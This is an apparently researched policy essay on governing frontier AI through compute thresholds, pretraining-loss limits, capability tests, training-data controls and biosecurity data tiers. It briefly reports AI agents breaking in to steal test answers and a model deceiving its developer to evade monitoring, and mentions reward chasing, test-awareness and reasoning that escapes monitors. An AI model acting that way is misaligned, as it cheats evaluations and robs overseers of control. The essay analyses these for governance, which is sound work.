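California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum, and the break-in injured nobody. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and thereby shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the agents' conduct may have met the first two conditions. They find the third hardest to satisfy, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

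None of those conditions depends on compute. If either OpenAI model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, McCandlish has identified a second reason the law did not apply to it. But even if the threshold had been 10²⁵, OpenAI would still have had a good argument that it had nothing to report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California itself held that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. AEI, a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion about the laws of all three states.

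Most of the proposed repairs also concern something other than the compute threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for independent testing at every stage of development, broader incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. A compute threshold could still determine which companies have these duties, but the events they must report would have to be defined separately.

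### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a capability takes R operations to train today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years the same capability takes R ÷ gᵗ. Setting this equal to a threshold T gives the time until a developer can reach the capability without crossing the line:

t = ln(R/T) ÷ ln(g)

The answer depends heavily on g, and the published estimates of g answer somewhat different questions.

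The long-standing estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given prediction error falls about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law with an added term for the passage of time to results from more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

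A newer estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with performance on tests. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100 per cent, so the researchers combined 38 of them into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

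where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 per cent. Because different models took different overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale even where they share few tests. Researchers can then compare the compute behind similar capabilities in different years. Test scores also reflect post-training, which probably accounts for part of the difference from the older figure.

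The highest estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measure how fast developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached. To produce them, researchers choose a capability level, find the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and fit a line through those records. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, so any single number from this method is hard to trust.

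Critics also objected that followers can train on the outputs of earlier models, that developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models known for using compute heavily, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. For someone worried about proliferation, catching up is the right measure. Even one of the method's critics expected a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

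With these rates, the formula gives the following times:

| Fall in required compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| From 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ | 1 year | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| From 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 15 months | 10 months |

If Nesov's guess about Fable 5 is right, the second row shows roughly how long California's threshold would keep covering new models of that ability. The first row is also the extra time a government gains by cutting a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Each further tenfold cut adds the same amount of time but also covers more ordinary models. At sixfold a year, a legislature would have to make such a cut about every 15 months to keep covering the same capability. A regulator with the power to change the threshold would keep up much better than a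 legislature that had to amend a statute.

The same arithmetic applies to export controls. If a rival is limited to a tenth of the leader's compute but has equally good algorithms, it reaches a given capability 1.3 to 2.1 years after the leader when efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the delay is only 10 months. Chinese models could therefore trail American ones by only months despite quite a severe shortage of chips, especially if Chinese developers also learn from models that others have released.

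The formula treats g as constant, but it may not be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published in November for 13 of its models. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Bigger training runs may explain some of this acceleration, so not all of it should be attributed to g. But a government that set its threshold using the average of the past decade would probably set it too high.

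### Compute spent when a model runs

All the thresholds in force count only the compute used in training. They leave out the compute used later to run a trained model for longer on each problem or to run more copies of it.

OpenAI's o3 was an early example of a model that performed better when it used more compute after training. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, reported that o3 had scored 75.7 per cent at one setting and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much compute. The extra compute went into longer reasoning and more attempts at each puzzle, so it would not have counted towards a training threshold.

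By a rough calculation, even a huge effort to solve one problem with a trained model takes far less compute than pretraining the model. At two operations per active parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token, ignoring the extra compute needed to handle long texts. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens, one answer takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A user who makes 100,000 attempts at the same problem and keeps the best one uses about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about a twenty-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for pretraining.

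A million copies of the model, each producing a million tokens a day, would together perform about 10²³ operations daily and match the compute used in the whole pretraining run in a little over three months. A million agents working on cyberattacks or AI research would matter more to a government than a single copy answering questions, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

Regulators could count this compute, since it also runs on chips in data centres. But they would need to look at the size and use of a company's whole stock of chips, because no individual model has a fixed total.

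### Pretraining loss as an alternative

If efficiency gains make compute figures misleading, a regulator might prefer to measure the result of training directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November 2026. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

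Loss is the average penalty a model incurs for its predictions on text it has not seen before:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at each step. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the other common term in this debate, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

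As 机器之心 summarises Pachocki's case, loss condenses a broad range of abilities into one number and does not saturate as tests do. It can be used to detect abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which some of the risky behaviour may appear. Algorithmic improvements in pretraining lower the loss, so a loss limit would not become less effective as a compute threshold does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who doubted that loss was exactly the right metric but, for this reason, thought it much better than compute alone.

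Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures for four OpenAI models illustrate this well. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method but a different numerical scale.

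| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the public index, finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal, so the disagreement is about how much those advances matter.

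The second objection is that once a number becomes a limit, developers have a reason to make it look worse without making the model worse. Kaplan's examples, as listed by 机器之心, include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and leaving a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training text. Customers never see pretraining loss, so a poor figure does the developer almost no harm. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They support a loss limit as one part of a larger regime but rank it below other ways of slowing development.

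Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards the riskier method of applying more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in the reward for even one can teach a model to chase scores in ways its developer did not intend.

As evidence, Kaplan compared four models that went through the same round of post-training. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is weak. The differences are modest, there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

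Lower loss could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things developers monitor. Kaplan answers that stronger base models also make better monitors. He may be right, but his published figures do not show which effect is larger.

Loss is also hard for an outside regulator to compare across developers. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase, where GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but on different text, so the two numbers are not comparable. A common limit would require a shared test set that every developer kept out of its training data, and someone with enough access to run the measurement. Compute is easier to check from outside, because a cloud provider's records can at least put an upper bound on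 the compute used in a customer's training run.

### Testing capability directly

Capability tests measure the finished model, including what reinforcement learning added. They are also harder to manipulate, because a developer that wants a low score must either release a worse product or lie about what the model can do, and auditors have a better chance of catching the lie.

The tests have their own weaknesses. Results are available only after training, when a model may already be in use inside the company, as OpenAI's unreleased model was in July. Using a single index also means assuming that capability is one quantity. When Ho and colleagues checked their fit, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images, which suggests that developers specialise. A model could have an unremarkable overall score and still be unusually good at finding software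 flaws. Results also depend on test conditions. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so its chart cannot fairly rank the two companies.

Kaplan therefore proposes using several measures together. Loss would remain an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to admitting independent evaluators, who would work inside the laboratory with access similar to staff's. This access may matter more than the choice of metric. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while Fable 5.2, the best model it had released, scored 179.4. Outsiders testing only released products would have missed the difference.

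### What compute still limits

Compute still matters. Kaplan, whose figures most undermined the 10²⁶ threshold, calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Laboratories use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a successful training run may follow many smaller ones that are not counted toward any threshold. How much new algorithms depend on such experiments is disputed, but a company with fewer chips can clearly try fewer ideas at a time.

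Compute controls limit deployment more directly. The million copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the earlier example would need nearly 4,000 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed. A company with a tenth of the chips could run a tenth of the copies. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute each copy needs but doesn't change that proportion, so a government that restricts a rival's chips still limits how widely the rival can use AI, even after the rival has learned to train a strong model.

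This suggests measuring a company's total compute and how the company uses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three metrics: the allocation of compute, the share of research that AI performs, and the quality of human oversight over AI agents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and the state of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Such figures would cover companies that cooperate, and a government could check total compute against chip sales and electricity use.

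Compute controls would not help much against a covert project. backslashN raised this problem with Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would share algorithmic advances publicly while inspectors watched every cluster large enough to exploit them. The plan depends on its monitoring floor, the smallest amount of compute that inspectors can reliably observe. Today 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 39 days, at a site drawing roughly 130 megawatts before cooling. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10,000 chips could reach the same capability in 39 days about 1.3 years from now, and 1,000 chips could do so about 2.6 years from now. The 1,000-chip cluster would draw around 1.3 megawatts, which is within the range of a large office building.

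## Controlling general training data

A covert developer with 1,000 chips would still need trillions of tokens of text and thousands of practice tasks to train a strong model. If a government could control this data, it could stop some projects that compute controls miss. Ordinary text and code are too widely copied to control. Material that developers pay experts to create is harder to get, and in 2026 American politicians began asking whether to stop companies from selling it to China.

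### Where the data come from

Most pretraining text starts as web pages. A program called a crawler fetches a page, saves it and follows its links to more pages. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls crawling perhaps the most common source of data for AI. A developer can run its own crawler or download the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected billions of pages since 2008. The developer then strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and discards low-quality pages. A website's owner can turn away crawlers in future but can't recall copies that have already been made.

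Developers also license material that sits behind logins and paywalls. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay the newspaper publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years. A publisher can withhold its own archive, though other publishers will have covered most of the same events. Open Future (2025) calls it a paradox that access to scarce proprietary data still gives a model an advantage even though the open web is abundant. Some developers already own such data. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets.

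People also write training examples to order. iFeng's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a contractor at Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Mercor could refuse a customer, but the customer could hire similar people elsewhere.

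Developers make synthetic data by having a model write new text or rewrite existing text, then keeping the output that passes a check. Outsiders can withhold synthetic data only if the developer depends on another company's model to generate it.

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice settings with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Excel. The model receives raw sales data and instructions to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares its table with a reference solution. Start-ups and older data suppliers sell environments, and developers also build their own. Software owners can make their products harder to copy. For example, Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail.

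### Why general data resist control

Sastry and colleagues rated data low on detectability, and the small amount of storage it needs supports that rating. At about four bytes per token, typical for English, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up roughly 130 terabytes. Five of the largest hard drives can hold that much, and the Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur carried more than half as much in their suitcases. Every leading developer already has a large collection of training data, so a government that closed off the open web would mostly hurt newcomers.

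Sources also substitute for one another. A model can learn grammar or the causes of the First World War from any of thousands of websites, so few owners could hold up development by refusing. A developer that runs short of text can use compute to make more. The K2 training data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. At two operations per active parameter, a model the size of V4-Pro could write that many with

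2 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is about a tenth of the compute used for V4-Pro's own pretraining. Throwing away bad output raises the cost, and using a smaller generator lowers it. Synthetic data are most dependable where software can check them, as in mathematics and code. Elsewhere, more errors get through.

The number of tokens in a dataset is a poor measure of its danger. A billion tokens on how to break into computers would make up 0.003 per cent of V4-Pro's training data, and a regulator looking at the total would not notice them. *Data-Centric AI Governance* proposes new methods for assessing this danger, including benchmarks for what a dataset enables a model to do. But those were plans for future papers, and data still have no common unit comparable to the FLOP.

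### What the law has changed

Copyright suits have cost developers the most money. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on three authors' books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover its permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. Buying the same books would have cost less than $10 million before scanning, assuming $20 a copy.

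Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models would harm the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Earlier that year, another judge had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. In November, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs.

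An article in Lawfare calls copyright suits an existential threat to leading American laboratories. In theory they could be, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, which would come to $72 billion for the books in the Anthropic settlement. Anthropic paid about 2 per cent of that, in the same month that it announced $13 billion of new investment. So far the suits have made data more expensive and encouraged developers to buy what they once pirated. A ruling requiring a licence for every work could restrict developers more, but it would favour the richest ones and have little effect on those training in China.

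Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required anyone placing a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, a large provider names its main public datasets and the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. It also states whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data. It gives the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A publisher may learn from the summary that a developer scraped its site, but a safety regulator would learn very little about what the model can do. The Act also requires a policy for respecting copyright, including machine-readable refusals by rights holders, but the summary requirement doesn't oblige anyone to leave data out.

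Many websites have begun to refuse crawlers. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers the owner wants to keep out, but crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, owners had fully restricted at least 28 per cent of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web dataset. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, and this blocking is harder to evade than robots.txt.

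The effect of these opt-outs on models appears to be small. In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues at two Swiss universities trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that had opted out. Excluding the sites hardly reduced the models' general knowledge, although leaving out major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Frontier models are far larger and might depend more on rare sources. But the result fits the argument about substitution, and developers still have copies of the sites from before the blocking began.

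Only the US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data was written to keep data from rivals. Since April 2025 it has banned or restricted deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of records on Americans. The thresholds range from just over 100 people for human genomic data to 100,000 for common identifiers, with health and financial records at 10,000. The rule applies even if names are removed or the records are encrypted. But it exempts data available in widely distributed media, which covers most of a web crawl. It also doesn't cover a worked tax return for an invented client, because the return describes no real person. The rule might deny a Chinese company the records for a specialised medical model, but a general model doesn't need them.

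### The case for governing data anyway

Most work on data policy concerns direct harm to consumers and creators, such as breaches of privacy. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, instead ask whether data could help governments monitor and restrain the most capable models. They accept that data are easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise. Their answer is to place duties on the people and companies that produce, collect, sell and train on data. Of the 15 mechanisms they survey, they recommend five, each of which has a fairly obvious weakness:

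| Mechanism | Who would act | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Data producers | Reveal that a developer trained on a dataset without permission | The developer may find and delete them |
| Filtering | Developers | Remove dangerous material before training | A developer that wants the dangerous ability will not filter |
| Dataset reporting | Developers and vendors | Show regulators what goes into models | Reports can be vague or false |
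| Better security | Holders of datasets and of the algorithms that generate them | Prevent theft | A single theft can release the data for good |
| Know-your-customer rules | Vendors | Identify buyers and refuse dangerous ones | Buyers can use front companies or build the data themselves |

A canary token is a unique string of characters that a producer hides in a dataset. Suppose the producer picks the string at random from a million possible ones. An investigator then measures the probability that a model assigns to each one. If the hidden string has the highest probability, the model almost certainly trained on the data, since this would happen by chance only one time in a million. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, or at least a model that will repeat the string. It also detects misuse only after training, so it is more useful in a lawsuit than for prevention.

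Reporting has more promise, because data can show what a developer is trying to build. For example, a purchase of 10,000 training tasks that reward working exploits would be a much stronger clue to a developer's aims than a chip count. A confidential report to a regulator could list such purchases, and the models used to generate synthetic data, in much more detail than the public summary the EU requires. This would help a government monitor companies that cooperate, but not covert projects, which would not file reports.

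Filtering also depends on cooperation. It suits rare knowledge with few ordinary uses, which may include some biological data. Removing everything that helps a model attack computers would be much harder, because a good programmer needs most of the same knowledge.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that synthetic data could undermine their mechanisms. When developers train on text their own models generate, there is no sale at which a vendor could check their identity, and outside producers can't plant canaries in the text. The case for these mechanisms is therefore stronger for data that developers still pay other people to make than for general text.

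### Whether specialised data are scarce enough to control

Developers can keep using one good web crawl for years, but they need a steady supply of reinforcement-learning tasks. Training of this kind compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

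1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73 per cent.

A developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time, so tasks lose value as models improve. A developer cut off from its task suppliers would probably start to notice the loss within a model generation or two.

Prices suggest that good tasks are scarce but affordable. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put them at $200 to $2,000 each, and two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, gives a sense of how many tasks a developer needs. The team had access to more than 2.2 million but trained on only 30,509, which would cost about $6 million to $61 million at the prices most interviewees gave. However, the team built most of its 147 environments itself and took many others from open sources, though it reports that getting models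 to learn from them took significant work.

Developers can also produce coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on the public site GitHub. It kept changes that came with tests, used a language model to work out how to install each program, and checked that the tests failed before the change and passed afterwards. This left 21,336 usable tasks. Another method inserts new bugs into working programs. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub. Developers have no test that is as easy to run for a legal opinion or a financial analysis, so they depend more on hired experts in those fields.

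A few data vendors are large, but their customers can replace them quickly. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI's annual revenue was close to $1 billion by January 2026. When Meta took over much of Scale in 2025, rival laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most. They switched to Surge, Mercor and others, and their models kept improving. By early 2026, more than 35 companies were selling training environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. TSMC's customers could not replace it as quickly if it stopped making AI chips.

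Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors. Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, though EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that no separate figure exists for environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments played a huge part in improving those laboratories' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They may be right, but they don't compare the models with versions trained without the purchased data.

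China's own data suppliers are growing quickly. UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September 2026 to raise money at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The same article puts the Chinese industry six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June, the government called for more experts to take part.

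Quality is a problem for these suppliers. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item. Workers labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded out the rest. Large buyers now test whether each supplier's data improve a model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data don't. Poor quality gives Chinese laboratories a reason to keep buying American data for now, but the buyers' testing may make the surviving Chinese suppliers better.

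Some in Washington want to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese developers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that policymakers have restricted chips but ignored data suppliers, and that they could act under existing law. In November the chairs of two House committees reported that American firms "are helping supply the data" behind Chinese models, in an investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between federal contracts and business with Chinese companies on a Pentagon list. That choice might be easy for Mercor, which drew only about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from China, according to Forbes figures cited in Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). But The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data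 Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office in 2027 to win more clients, including Chinese developers.

A sales ban would also depend on vendors' security. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the data were allegedly on sale for $1 million, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Outsiders did not know how much of the data was for training and how much was contractors' personal information. Kannegieter concludes that the government should help protect these companies, and that data leaks make controlling chips more important.

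American officials could probably enforce a ban on sales to named Chinese laboratories, at least against the largest vendors, which have contracts and payment records to audit. If Huxiu's estimate of the gap between the two industries is right, the ban might delay Chinese work on expert tasks by six months to a year, and work on coding by less, because automatic methods work well there. It would also give Chinese suppliers a larger home market, much as Buchanan feared chip controls would. American developers could keep buying, so the ban would not slow AI development in general.

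## Restricting sensitive biological data

Some biological data are much easier to control than web text or code. Measurements of what makes a virus spread or evade immunity come from expensive experiments in a few laboratories, and the most useful datasets may not exist yet. AI models trained on such data usually fall below the compute thresholds now in force. A government that wants to keep AI from helping someone design a pandemic virus may therefore find data a better target than compute.

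### Biological models and language models

Biological models learn from data such as DNA sequences, protein sequences or protein structures, whereas language models learn biology from text such as papers and textbooks. A genome model, for example, predicts the next letter of DNA much as a language model predicts the next token. After enough training, it can estimate the effect of a mutation or propose a new sequence. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern is about biological models, not the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

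Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but biological models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore concludes that preventing misuse must depend mostly on controls outside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that biological models are typically open-weight and smaller than frontier language models, which makes them easier to share and modify.

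Evo 2 is a good example. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a genome model trained on DNA from organisms of every major type. NVIDIA, which helped build it, lists a version with 40 billion parameters and training data of 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. If the model saw each letter once, the usual rule gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

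That is about a fifth of the European Union's threshold and 2 per cent of California's, though it would have exceeded the revoked American threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models.

Biological models depend heavily on data. Scientists don't know the underlying rules of much of biology, so models have to learn them from large datasets, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains. AlphaFold needed the structures of roughly 150,000 proteins before it could predict hundreds of millions more, according to *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity. Developers now lack functional data, which link a change in a sequence to a change in what an organism does. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies this shortage as a current barrier to more capable models. Because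 new datasets tend to come before new abilities, a government could also monitor datasets for early warning of those abilities.

The data shortage may ease as automated laboratories, some of which researchers can hire remotely, take over more of the work of producing data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also report that companies are turning to synthetic biological data. Synthetic data are probably a poor substitute for measuring a property that nobody has measured before, but better models could narrow the difference.

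### The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels

In early 2026 Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, Pannu and their colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments sort data on pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. A companion paper by many of the same people, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out the tiers:

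| Level | What falls in it | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Users of a managed service that logs access and limits downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
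| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Users screened in advance, in a secure environment with further checks |

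At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to secure computers that hold the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to English health records in this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also have to stop users from exporting the weights of models they trained. None of the existing examples involves large AI training runs, which Bloomfield and colleagues accept might need special computing clusters.

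The rules would apply only to newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them, and scientists would classify their data before collecting any. A committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Private laboratories would also have to comply, whereas many earlier American rules on risky research bound only institutions that took government money. If Congress were slow to act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could start by attaching conditions to its grants. According to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Bloomfield and Pannu, most data in the high tiers come from the United States. American rules alone could therefore achieve a good deal, although other countries with major biological laboratories would eventually need to adopt similar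 ones.

Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed this framework. The companion paper reports only that they endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The specific tiers therefore have less backing than Axios suggested, and Bloomfield and colleagues call them hypotheses to test. The Board would still have to decide which virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data belong in each tier.

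### What happens when developers leave viruses out

Several developers have already excluded viral data voluntarily. The Evo 2 team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. When the team checked the effect, it found that the exclusion had weakened both the model's understanding of human viral sequences and its predictions about them, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks with the excluded viruses. The training data did include viruses that infect bacteria. ScienceBlog also reports that 16 AI-designed viruses of this type, about 5.6 per cent of the designs, worked against their target bacteria.

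The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed viral data from an open version, and that version too became worse at virus-related tasks. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which ESM3 still reproduced known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

The best evidence on how the effect of filtering changes with model size comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by AISI in October. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because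 one might expect larger models to infer more of what they had not seen. But the study also found that later training can restore ability that filtering had removed.

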